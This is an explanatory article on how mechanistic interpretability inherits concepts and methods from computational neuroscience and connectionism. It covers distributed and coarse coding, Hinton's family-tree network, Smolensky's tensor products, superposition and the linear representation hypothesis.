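# Computational neuroscience and connectionism as the source of mechanistic interpretability

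## Background: two sciences of neural networks and the claim that joins them

Mechanistic interpretability explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by their internal parts and the causal relations between those parts. The field exists because engineers design only the procedure by which a network learns, so a trained network can translate a page or recognise a face without anyone, including its makers, knowing how it does so. Two older fields had already spent decades on networks of simple connected units. Computational neuroscience studies the brain, and connectionism built artificial networks as models of the mind. The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025) that mechanistic interpretability took nearly all of its ideas and working habits from these two fields.

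### What a network is

A neural network consists of units and the connections between them. Each unit holds a single number, its activation, and each connection has a strength, its weight. To find the activation of a unit $u$, one multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$a_u = f\left(\sum_i w_{iu}\, a_i\right)$$

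The function may be a simple threshold. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the threshold is 0.65, so a summed input of 0.7 switches the unit on and one of 0.2 leaves it off. Weights can be negative, in which case the sending unit inhibits the receiving one.

Units usually come in layers. The first layer holds the input (such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture), the last holds the answer, and the "hidden" layers lie between. Two fully connected layers of 100 units each have 10,000 weights between them. At any moment, the state of one such layer is a list of 100 numbers, which can be treated as a vector, or a point in a 100-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Much of both neuroscience and interpretability is geometry in such spaces.

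A neural network learns its weights from examples instead of having them set by hand. In the standard method, backpropagation, the weights start at random. The algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to estimate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network tends to give the right answers, often even on examples that were not in the training set. The trained weights form a very large table of unlabelled numbers.

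Most current language models are transformers, a design in which every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is therefore a plain sum,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

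where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ brings in from other tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what it computes at that token alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this sum as central, because it lets researchers split a computation into one contribution per component.

### Explaining brains, minds and trained networks

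Computational neuroscientists study how nervous systems compute. They record neural activity, model it mathematically, and try to work out what information it carries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, over the decades, researchers divided broad questions, such as how the brain recognises objects, into narrower ones. They now ask separately what a neuron or a population represents, how that information is distributed across many cells, how it changes from stage to stage, and which of it downstream neurons pick up.

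Connectionism is not sharply separate from computational neuroscience, but connectionists tend to leave out the biological detail and focus on memory, language and reasoning. Their work goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks of neuron-like units can carry out logical calculations. It nearly ended after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network without hidden layers cannot compute even "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both). Backpropagation, which can train hidden layers, revived the field in the 1980s.

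The movement's central text was a two-volume collection of 1986, which McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton opened with *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*. They opposed the classical view, which holds that the mind works like a digital computer and manipulates strings of symbols according to rules. They proposed instead that knowledge is stored in the strengths of connections, or weights. On their account, memory stores only the weights that let the network re-create a pattern, not a copy of the pattern, and learning is the search for the right weights. A network could give each thing it knows its own unit, which would be a local code, but they preferred a distributed representation, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

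Their simplest example has four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell. The sight of a rose is a pattern of +1s and −1s over the first four units, and its smell is another such pattern over the second four. Each weight is 0.25 times the product of the two activations it connects. Presenting the sight then reproduces the smell exactly, because each smell unit receives four contributions of 0.25, all with the correct sign. If one sight unit is blank, every smell unit still gets the correct sign, at three quarters of full strength. The weights for a steak can be calculated the same way and added to those for the rose. If the two sight patterns are uncorrelated, a single network handles both associations. Every weight is now the sum of a rose part and a steak part, which gives a first idea of why trained networks are hard to interpret.

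Connectionists disagreed about how far their approach threatened the classical view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, some thought that the brain's network implements a symbol processor at a more abstract level of description, while the radicals wanted to remove symbols from cognitive science altogether. McClelland and colleagues welcomed the models' likeness to the brain, but as "cognitive scientists" they were interested mainly for psychological and computational reasons.

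Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the trained network itself, whether or not it resembles a brain or a mind. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that we understand how a network makes decisions when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it. In the approach they call reverse engineering, researchers split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Barez and colleagues also require a mechanistic study to look inside the model and support causal claims by intervening there. By that rule, a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations, counts as mechanistic only when someone uses the direction it found to change what the network does.

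Researchers in this field have one enormous advantage over neuroscientists, which is that they can read and alter every activation and every weight.

### Sharkey's thesis

People who work on interpretability often describe it as "pre-paradigmatic", but Sharkey disputes this. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who in 1962 described how sciences develop. A paradigm, in the wide sense, is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, methods, instruments and values. While a paradigm lasts, scientists do normal science, which Kuhn likened to puzzle-solving because the paradigm supplies both the problems and the tools, and a competent researcher can expect to succeed. Results that don't fit the paradigm are called anomalies, and scientists ignore them or explain them away where they can. If enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists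 lose confidence in the paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis. A crisis may end in a revolution, in which a rival paradigm replaces the old one.

A pre-paradigmatic field has not yet entered this cycle. Its competing schools differ in their procedures and even their metaphysics, and they spend much of their effort arguing about fundamentals. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton, when each writer on optics felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

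"Paradigm" can also mean, more narrowly, one admired piece of work that later researchers take as their model, such as Maxwell's mathematics of the electromagnetic field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* reads Kuhn as holding that consensus in a mature science is mainly consensus on such exemplars. Sharkey uses the wide sense, and his definition covers concepts, theories, research methods, postulates, and standards for what counts as a legitimate contribution.

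He claims that mechanistic interpretability was never pre-paradigmatic, because it "inherits almost every concept, method and standard for what constitutes a legitimate contribution" from computational neuroscience and connectionism. He calls these shared concepts, methods and standards the CNC paradigm. In the next sentence he weakens the claim to "most of the concepts and methods", which could still be true despite a fair number of counterexamples.

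Sharkey lists four concepts:

- Networks represent things. Activity inside them stands for something, typically a property of the input, which interpretability researchers call a feature.
- Representations can be distributed across many neurons or several parts of a network.
- Representations can add together linearly, an idea he credits to the connectionist Paul Smolensky's work of 1990. Its current form is the linear representation hypothesis, on which features correspond to directions in activation space and active features add up.
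- Representations can form hierarchies, with more abstract ones built on less abstract ones, as in the visual system.

In the third item, he writes that representations can be "superposed", which is easy to confuse with "superposition", the term interpretability researchers use for storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Sharkey treats that as a separate idea. He thinks it first appeared in interpretability in about 2016, well before Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied it in depth in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and he tentatively traces it to 1997 work on the visual cortex.

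He calls several methods "spiritually identical" in the two fields. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite a given unit, which is roughly what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with single neurons in 1959. Researchers in both fields also alter parts of a network to see what changes. Neuroscientists have burned brain tissue, cooled it to switch it off, and stimulated neurons with light, while interpretability researchers delete or overwrite activations. Both fields use statistical techniques such as dimensionality reduction and sparse coding to describe the activity of many units more simply. Neuroscientists developed some of these techniques for their own data.

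*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds the linear probe to this list and treats it as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of reading information from patterns in brain scans. It also adds representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues published in 2008 for measurements of brain activity and others later applied to artificial networks.

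Sharkey's example of a shared standard is that, in either field, showing that a neuron takes part in an interesting representation counts as a respectable contribution. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in a human brain in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network in 2021. This standard comes closer than anything else on his list to Kuhn's narrow sense of "paradigm", because it concerns the kind of finding that researchers hold up as worth repeating.

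### How far the claim goes

Sharkey marked the post "Vague and handwavy" and called some of its claims subjective, because they depend on definitions that others may reasonably reject. He grants that whether mechanistic interpretability belongs to neuroscience or to machine learning is a matter of perspective, and that he finds neuroscience the more natural home partly because of his own path into the subject. Seen as part of machine learning, the field "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic". Its researchers have had to fight for its recognition there as a legitimate subfield, and for agreement on a basic set of facts, concepts and practices.

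Some later evidence fits that second view. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and notes that its practitioners share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". This counts against Sharkey's position but probably doesn't refute it. If consensus rests mainly on exemplars, researchers could share a paradigm for years before agreeing on how to define its central term.

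A field's paradigm may also not be a good one. Sharkey himself thought the inheritance was unfortunate, since computational neuroscience had not made a huge amount of progress, which he attributed to the difficulty of doing computational science on brains. Adam Shai, replying to the post, suspected that the framework was also at fault. He pointed out that artificial networks had been easy to experiment on for several years, so one could already see how far the CNC approach gets without the practical obstacles. Sharkey thought current ideas were closer to correct than Shai did, but wrote that knowing the older literature might have saved interpretability researchers only some time, not a huge amount.

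Where the ideas came from and whether they are any good are separate questions that need different evidence. Tracing their origin requires a historical record of who read whom, and when. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because two groups studying similar objects may arrive at the same method independently. The evidence is stronger when later work visibly builds on earlier work. Barez and colleagues give the example of sparse autoencoders, which build directly on decades of work in sparse coding. These are small networks that re-describe another network's activations using a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Language processing is another possible source of ideas. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records complaints from researchers in that area that mechanistic interpretability was "rediscovering" methods they had already refined.

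The inherited ideas and methods have to be tested on the networks they are meant to explain. Theory and toy models can show that a certain code would work, but not whether any large network uses it. Recording single units and comparing whole populations can reveal what information is present, but Hu and colleagues stress that this is far from showing that the system uses the information. In human vision, experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, yet only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. Statistical decomposition has a different weakness, because the same activity may split into parts in more than one way. Interventions get closer to mechanism because they can show that a part matters to a behaviour, although several accounts of what the part does may fit the same effect.

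Experimenters need to check all of these methods on systems whose workings they already know. The remaining kind of evidence is analysis of the weights, where interpretability may be able to borrow least from the CNC paradigm. Sharkey observes that CNC work rarely deals with connection strengths, and guesses that this is because synapses are much harder to measure than neural activity. In an artificial network, every weight can be read directly, and parameter decomposition, the approach he favours, starts from the weights.

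## Theory: how a pattern over many units can represent one thing

Anyone studying a trained network's activity or weights needs some idea of what form its knowledge could take. Connectionists worked out several possibilities on paper and in small simulations. *Distributed Representations*, a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart in the 1986 collection, compares local codes, which use one unit for each thing, with distributed codes, which use overlapping patterns across many units.

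### Local and distributed codes

In a local code, the layout of the network mirrors what it stores, which makes the code easy to understand and build. Hinton and colleagues suspected that many people had mistaken this convenience for efficiency. They presented distributed codes as one way of implementing more abstract schemes, such as rules or webs of linked concepts, and expected the implementation to add useful properties. They considered distributed codes compatible with the evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs. Mental images and sentence structures would occupy separate modules, with distributed patterns inside each one.

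They valued generalisation most. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning this changes the weights leading out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" includes many of the same units, it will now also tend somewhat to produce "likes onions". In a local code, learning about chimpanzees doesn't affect the gorilla unit unless the designer adds another mechanism, such as letting activity spread between units for similar concepts.

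The network can also correct an overgeneralisation if one group of units has the same pattern for every ape and a second group has a different pattern for each species. At first, the network links the liking for onions to the patterns in both groups. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weights from the shared group fall back, and the liking stays linked to the pattern specific to chimpanzees. All this depends on similar things having similar patterns, and overlap between the patterns of unrelated things only causes errors.

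A distributed code can also add new concepts more easily, because it needs only a new pattern over the existing units, which small changes to many weights can produce. A local code needs a spare unit that already has the right connections. Among a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one is connected to a given six is about one in a million.

To test how well a distributed code withstands damage, Hinton and colleagues chose a task that ought to favour local codes: producing a word's meaning from its spelling. The spelling of a simple word is almost unrelated to its meaning, so generalising from one word to another doesn't help. Their network had 30 letter units, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for elements of meaning, and it learned 20 three-letter strings with randomly chosen meanings. Each intermediate unit helped represent many words.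 After long training, the network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

If the network had one intermediate unit per word, removing a unit would wipe out one word. Instead, removing a unit made several words slightly less reliable. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these the output was exactly the meaning of another word. The paper compares this to deep dyslexia, in which a person with brain damage may look at "peach" and say "apricot".

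Hinton and colleagues then added noise to the weights, which cut performance from 99.3% to 64.3%. With retraining, the network relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them. When they left a few words out of the retraining, those words improved too, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. Every weight helped store every word, so practice on some words removed noise that was harming the rest. They proposed this spontaneous recovery as a signature of distributed representation, which makes it one of the few claims in the chapter that someone could test on a network without first knowing how it encodes information.

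Their calculation for a simplified version of the network shows why so much sharing need not cause confusion. Let each word switch on $u$ intermediate units, let each intermediate unit serve $w$ words, and let an element of meaning come on only if every active intermediate unit supports it. An element that does not belong to the word, but occurs in a proportion $p$ of all word meanings, then comes on by mistake with probability

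$$f = \left[1-(1-p)^{\,w-1}\right]^{u}.$$

Suppose 40 units are active and each serves 80 words. The chance of a mistake is about $3.5\times10^{-11}$ if the elements occur in 1% of meanings, but about 0.99 if they occur in 10%, so the code is reliable only when the elements are rare.

### Coarse coding

Sharing units can also make a code more precise. A unit's receptive field is the range of inputs that activate it. To record the position of a dot on a plane, one could cover the plane with small, non-overlapping fields, one per unit. Coarse coding instead uses large, overlapping fields, so a dot activates many units at once and the combination of active units gives the dot's position.

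Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy, $a$, by how many times the pattern of active units changes as the dot moves a standard distance in a straight line. The pattern changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a field. Scatter $n$ circular fields of radius $r$ at random. The dot's path cuts through every field whose centre lies within $r$ of it, so the relevant centres lie in a strip of width $2r$, and their number grows in proportion to $nr$. In a space of $k$ dimensions the strip becomes a tube whose cross-section has $k-1$ dimensions, which gives

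$$a \propto n\,r^{\,k-1}.$$

Bigger fields therefore locate the dot more accurately. On a plane, doubling the radius doubles the accuracy. For an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by $2^5 = 32$. With small separate fields, accuracy grows only as the $k$th root of the number of units, where $k$ is the number of dimensions. Doubling the accuracy in six dimensions then takes 64 times as many units, compared with twice as many for coarse coding.

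Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives a simple example, in which a grid of fine square cells is replaced with three overlapping grids whose cells are three times as wide, each grid shifted relative to the others. Each coarse grid needs a ninth as many units as the fine grid, so the three together need a third as many, and the three active units together still identify a single fine cell. The lecture also notes that coarse coding gains nothing in one dimension, as the formula implies, since $r^{0}=1$.

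The method fails when features are too close together. If two dots are close, many fields contain both, and the pattern no longer shows where each one is. Hinton and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a field should be about as wide as the usual distance between features present at once. They argue that wide fields help because an on/off unit carries the most information when it is on half the time, and units with narrow fields are nearly always off. If features are already so dense that narrowly tuned units are on half the time, widening the fields can only make things worse.

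A more serious limit is that nearby points activate nearly the same units, so they tend to have similar effects on later layers. The code therefore suits spatial tasks, where a small shift in position rarely calls for a completely different response, but few tasks in which nearby points need opposite responses.

Coarse coding makes single units harder to interpret. Cells further along the visual pathway have larger receptive fields, and neuroscientists usually take this to mean that the cells recognise a thing wherever it appears. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that one would also expect large fields if the cells served to locate the thing precisely. Recording which stimuli excite one cell can't distinguish between these explanations, so one would have to look at the cells together.

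### The family-tree network

A designer who picks the patterns by hand can give gorillas and chimpanzees similar ones. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) set out to show that backpropagation could find suitable patterns without a designer.

Hinton drew up two family trees of the same shape, one with twelve English people and the other with twelve Italians. Twelve relationships, such as "father" and "aunt", yield 104 facts about them. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to output everyone who fitted, so "Colin" and "has-aunt" had to produce both of Colin's aunts. The input was a local code, with one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relationship, so it contained no information about which people were similar. The 24 person units fed six hidden units, and this bottleneck forced the network to represent each person with six numbers.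 The relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then an output layer with one unit for each person.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes. To make the weights easier to interpret, he shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. Each person had a single input unit, so the 24 weights into a hidden unit showed how strongly each person excited or inhibited it, and he could read the unit's role from them.

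One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the corresponding place in the family tree had very similar patterns. Another unit encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training facts did not include generation or branch, but the network learned to encode them because they helped it predict the answers.

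None of the six person units encoded a person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explained that the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the network didn't need the first person's sex. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer. He expected that a term like "spouse" would have made the network encode the first person's sex too. A researcher who assumed that any sensible description of a family must include sex would have searched the six person units for it and not found it.

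He trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right on one run and three on the other. The test was tiny, but simple association would have done badly on it, because in training the first person in each test fact had appeared only with other answers.

In this experiment, as in much of the interpretability work that followed, a researcher trains a network, examines its hidden units and names the features they encode. Hinton did not switch off the generation unit to see which answers went wrong, but that matters less here than it usually would. Everything about the first person has to pass through those six units, so the network must be using what they carry. The labels are less certain, and Hinton avoided the question of whether a network "really understands" what "old" means by describing a unit as a way of dividing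 people into two sets.

### Composition and superposition

Hinton's network represented a person as a combination of properties, such as Italian and middle generation. The word network represented unrelated words using shared units. Connectionists called both codes distributed, but the interpretability researcher Chris Olah thinks they should be distinguished. His informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023), which has the same title as the 1986 chapter, explains the difference with examples that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989.

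The task is to represent one of four shapes in one of four colours, sixteen objects in all, with units that are either on or off.

| Code | Units needed | What one unit stands for | Units on for one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One shape in one colour | 1 |
| Separate colour and shape units | 8 | One colour or one shape | 2 |
| Dense | 4 | Nothing by itself | 0 to 4 |

The local code uses the most units, but it can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. It also lets a unit in the next layer pick out any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

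With separate colour and shape units, a later unit can't respond to a black circle and a white triangle without also responding to a black triangle or a white circle. Let $b$, $w$, $c$ and $t$ be the weights from the units for black, white, circle and triangle, and let $\theta$ be the threshold. Responding to the first two objects requires $b+c>\theta$ and $w+t>\theta$, so $b+c+w+t>2\theta$. Not responding to the other two requires $b+t\le\theta$ and $w+c\le\theta$, so $b+c+w+t\le2\theta$, which is a contradiction. This is the "exclusive or" problem. The code is also ambiguous when two objects are present, because a red circle and a blue square switch on the same four units as a red square and a blue circle. Hinton and colleagues had described this as the binding problem. Their remedy was to add units only for the combinations that the task requires.

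Separate units for colours and shapes make it easy to generalise, because whatever the next layer learns about green applies to every green shape, including any absent from training. The dense code is the most compact, since four on/off units have exactly sixteen states, one for each object. But if the states are assigned to objects arbitrarily, a weighted sum of the units can't pick out most of the colours or shapes.

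Olah uses the local code to warn users of linear probes. A probe trained to detect red would succeed by adding up the activations of the four units for red objects, although in his view this code has no "red" feature.

Olah sees two separate strategies in Thorpe's examples, which could also be read as points on one scale from local to distributed. In composition, a network represents an object by several independent features that can occur in any combination, as in the eight-unit code. In superposition, patterns for different things share units so that the layer can store more of them than it has units. Olah argues that the two strategies compete because a layer of $m$ on/off units has only $2^m$ states. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ states, so $n$ can't exceed $m$. If exactly one feature occurs at a time, each needs only one state, so the layer has room for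 $2^m$ features, though the next layer needs a nonlinear function to read them.

Twenty units that are each either on or off have 1,048,576 possible states. That is enough to represent 20 features that can occur in any combination, 1,447 features if at most two occur together, or more than a million if no two occur together. These are upper limits based only on the number of states, and the next layer might not be able to read the features.

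Real features fall in between, because a typical input has only a few of the many possible features. Thorpe described a mixed code of this kind, in which units A and B together represent green, and units D and E together represent square. The code can still represent a colour and a shape at the same time, but colours share units with other colours, and shapes with other shapes. The theory of superposition deals with how many more features than dimensions a layer can store.

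Olah did not claim to be the first to draw the distinction, and asked readers to send earlier examples. The distinction is useful because people often credit distributed representation with both generalising to new cases and storing more features than there are units, although more of one generally means less of the other. It also matters for whether interpretability is feasible, because a researcher can understand a compositional code one feature at a time, without studying every combination.

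### Do patterns have parts?

None of these codes represents structure easily. A thinker has to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", even though both have the same parts. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn, who defended the classical view, argued that connectionist representations can't do this properly because they have no constituents.

In a classical machine, the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A" as a part, so a single rule that turns anything of the form P&Q into P works however long P and Q are. In a connectionist network, a node labelled "A&B" may excite a node labelled "A", but only the label has parts, and changing the labels would not change what the machine does. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought distributed codes had the same problem, because spreading a node over a thousand units does not give it constituents. Having the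 units stand for small features of a concept does not help either. "Has a handle" may be part of what "cup" means, but it is not part of the symbol in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

They considered solving this by building the role into each feature, so that the belief that John loves Mary becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. But if the same mind also believes that Bill hates Sally, the combined set is identical to the one for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". This is the same confusion as with the red circle and the blue square. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would prevent it, but the mind would then need about as many basic features as there are sentences. They cite George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

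Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rested on two claims about thought. The first, systematicity, is that anyone able to think a given thought can also think certain related ones. The second, productivity, is that the number of thoughts a mind can have is in principle unlimited. Rumelhart and McClelland had already declined to accept productivity because people can hardly process sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed that difficulty to limited memory, and pointed out that people easily follow sentences like those in the nursery rhyme "The House That Jack Built", which also add one clause to another.

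Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network could implement a classical symbol system, but they thought connectionism would then be a theory of the mind's hardware and add nothing about thinking. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had made many attempts at structured representation, so the need for structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. In one such attempt, in their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues suggested combining each item with its role into a new pattern, then adding these patterns together to represent the whole. They left open how to combine an item with its role.

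### Tensor products

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) gave an exact method for representing symbolic structures as patterns over many units. He began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and presented it at a conference in 1987 in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*.

In Smolensky's scheme, a structure is a set of roles, each with a filler, and both roles and fillers are vectors. To bind a filler $\mathbf f$ to a role $\mathbf r$, one multiplies every element of $\mathbf f$ by every element of $\mathbf r$. The resulting table of numbers is their tensor product, $\mathbf f\otimes\mathbf r$, with one unit for each entry. The sum of these tables represents the whole structure. Older texts call this additive combination superposition.

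Take John $=(1,1)$ and Mary $=(1,-1)$ as fillers, and agent $=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and patient $=(0.8,\,-0.6)$ as roles. The roles are at right angles and have length 1. For "John loves Mary", leaving out the verb,

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{John}\otimes\text{agent}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Mary}\otimes\text{patient}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.2\\-0.2&1.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

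To find the agent, multiply each row of the sum by the agent vector and add. The first row gives $1.4\times0.6+0.2\times0.8=1$ and the second $-0.2\times0.6+1.4\times0.8=1$, so the answer is $(1,1)$, which is John. The patient vector gives $(1,-1)$, which is Mary. With the roles exchanged, the sum would be

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.2\\0.2&-1.4\end{pmatrix},$$

so the code distinguishes the two sentences. Simply adding John to Mary gives $(2,0)$ either way.

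Now let the patient role be $(1,0)$, which is not at right angles to agent. The sum becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.6&0.8\\-0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

and asking for the agent yields $(1.6,\,0.4)$. That is John plus 0.6 of Mary. Smolensky proved that the error always has this form. When one reads role $i$, the filler of role $j$ intrudes with weight $\cos\theta_{ij}\,\lVert\mathbf r_j\rVert/\lVert\mathbf r_i\rVert$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two roles. Here the cosine is 0.6. This is an early and exact description of what interpretability researchers call interference.

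One can remove the error by reading with a different vector. In the example, $(0,\,1.25)$ gives 1 when multiplied by agent and 0 when multiplied by patient, and applying it to the table returns exactly $(1,1)$. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. But a space of $N$ dimensions has room for only $N$ independent roles. Beyond that number the representation degrades gradually. For roles chosen at random, Smolensky calculated that the combined errors grow as large as the correct filler at around

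$$n=\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}(N-1)}+1$$

bindings. That is about 13 for 101 role units and 126 for 10,001. The estimate is pessimistic, because it adds up the sizes of the errors when in practice many of them cancel.

The method needs many units. Binding a filler of 100 units to a role of 100 units takes 10,000, and binding the result to another role of 100 takes a million. Adding two structures together can also lose track of which parts belong to which structure. In Smolensky's example, where the roles are "first" and "second" letter, adding "ab" to "cd" gives the same result as adding "ad" to "cb". So the pattern for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" is still ambiguous if both clauses use the same agent and patient roles. More specific roles, such as "is followed by b" instead of "first", remove the ambiguity, but they bring back some of the growth in the number of features that Fodor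 and Pylyshyn complained about.

Whether tensor products answer the objection depends on what counts as a constituent. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the parts of a symbol to be physical parts of the state, and to cause what happens next. In the summed table, no separate group of units represents John, though a simple network can extract him. Smolensky expected networks to process the whole pattern at once, in ways that symbolic rules would describe only approximately, and did not want them merely to implement symbols. His reply on systematicity seems good, since anything that can fill one role can fill another by the same mechanism. But it proves only that a network can be systematic. Other networks would not be, and the mathematics gives no reason why learning should produce a systematic one.

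### Binding in trained networks

Theory can establish that a code would work, how many units it would need, what errors it would introduce and how it would limit later layers. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks learn that code. For tensor products, experiments had given mixed results by mid-2024, when Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) surveyed the subject in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. One study looked for codes of this family in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and got largely negative results. Another found signs of them in recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one step at a time.

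Wattenberg and Viégas think a cheaper scheme suits transformers better. To bind $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf y$ in order, multiply each by its own fixed matrix and add the results:

$$\mathbf r = A\mathbf x + B\mathbf y.$$

The result has no more entries than $\mathbf x$ or $\mathbf y$, so it needs no extra units, but the same space has to hold twice as many directions, and the result is harder to read accurately. An attention layer does something similar when it takes information from other tokens, transforms it with a matrix and adds it to the residual stream.

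If transformers work like this, one concept could have several directions, such as $\mathbf v$ when it applies to the current token and $A\mathbf v$ when it applies to the previous one. A researcher compiling a list of features would count the same concept twice. The direction that best detects toxic text might also differ from the one that best suppresses it. Wattenberg and Viégas offer this as conjecture, though they cite several reports in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best for changing it.

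Language models may also represent a relation across several tokens. In 2001 Alberto Paccanaro and Hinton proposed that two vectors stand in a given relation when one is approximately a fixed linear function of the other, and according to the survey, a 2023 study found something like this in how language models relate entities. On how models attach attributes to entities, the survey relies on a 2023 study by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, which found that models seem to use markers like the ID numbers that link records in a database. In a text about a red cup and a blue plate, "red" and "cup" would carry similar markers, and so would "blue" and "plate", but the markers would differ between the two pairs. More exactly, there is a matrix $A_{\mathrm{id}}$ such that tokens $\mathbf t_i$ and $\mathbf t_j$ belong together when $A_{\mathrm{id}}\mathbf t_i\approx A_{\mathrm{id}}\mathbf t_j$.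 A 2024 study by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues described a circuit that seems to use pointers instead. Certain attention heads pass along the position of a token, and the model uses that position to find information about an entity elsewhere in the text.

Both mechanisms solve the problem of the red circle and the blue square without a unit for every combination. But a marker only has to match its partner and differ from the rest, so its value may be effectively random from one text to the next. Interpretability methods such as linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which find directions that keep their meaning across many texts, might therefore fail to detect the markers.

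## Theory and toy models: storing more features than there are dimensions

A network can read Smolensky's tensor products without error only if there are no more roles than dimensions. Many interpretability researchers think language models far exceed this kind of limit, because a model seems to represent many more features than any of its layers has units. If they are right, the directions of these features must overlap, and too much overlap causes one feature to register as another.

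### Two meanings of "superposition"

The connectionists' sense of "superposition", adding patterns together, still appears in recent work. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues described a transformer's representation of a word as a "linear superposition" of learned factors. Since 2022, interpretability researchers have usually used the word to mean storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Ten features along ten perpendicular directions can be added together, so they are superposed in the older sense but not in the newer one.

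*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, adopts a definition of superposition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder must be able to read all the features to within a stated error. The survey illustrates the first condition with two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so neither feature interferes with reading the other, and there is no superposition. Showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions also requires counting the features that the decoder can read.

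### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this presupposes that features have directions. The linear representation hypothesis states that the activations $h$ of a layer on an input $x$ are a weighted sum,

$$h(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i(x)\,\mathbf w_i ,$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that input and $\mathbf w_i$ is the feature's direction in a space of $m$ dimensions. The strengths may depend on the input in very complicated ways. Only the last step, from strengths to activations, has to be linear.

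An early example came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". We would expect this if the vector for "king" were approximately the sum of a royal direction and a male direction.

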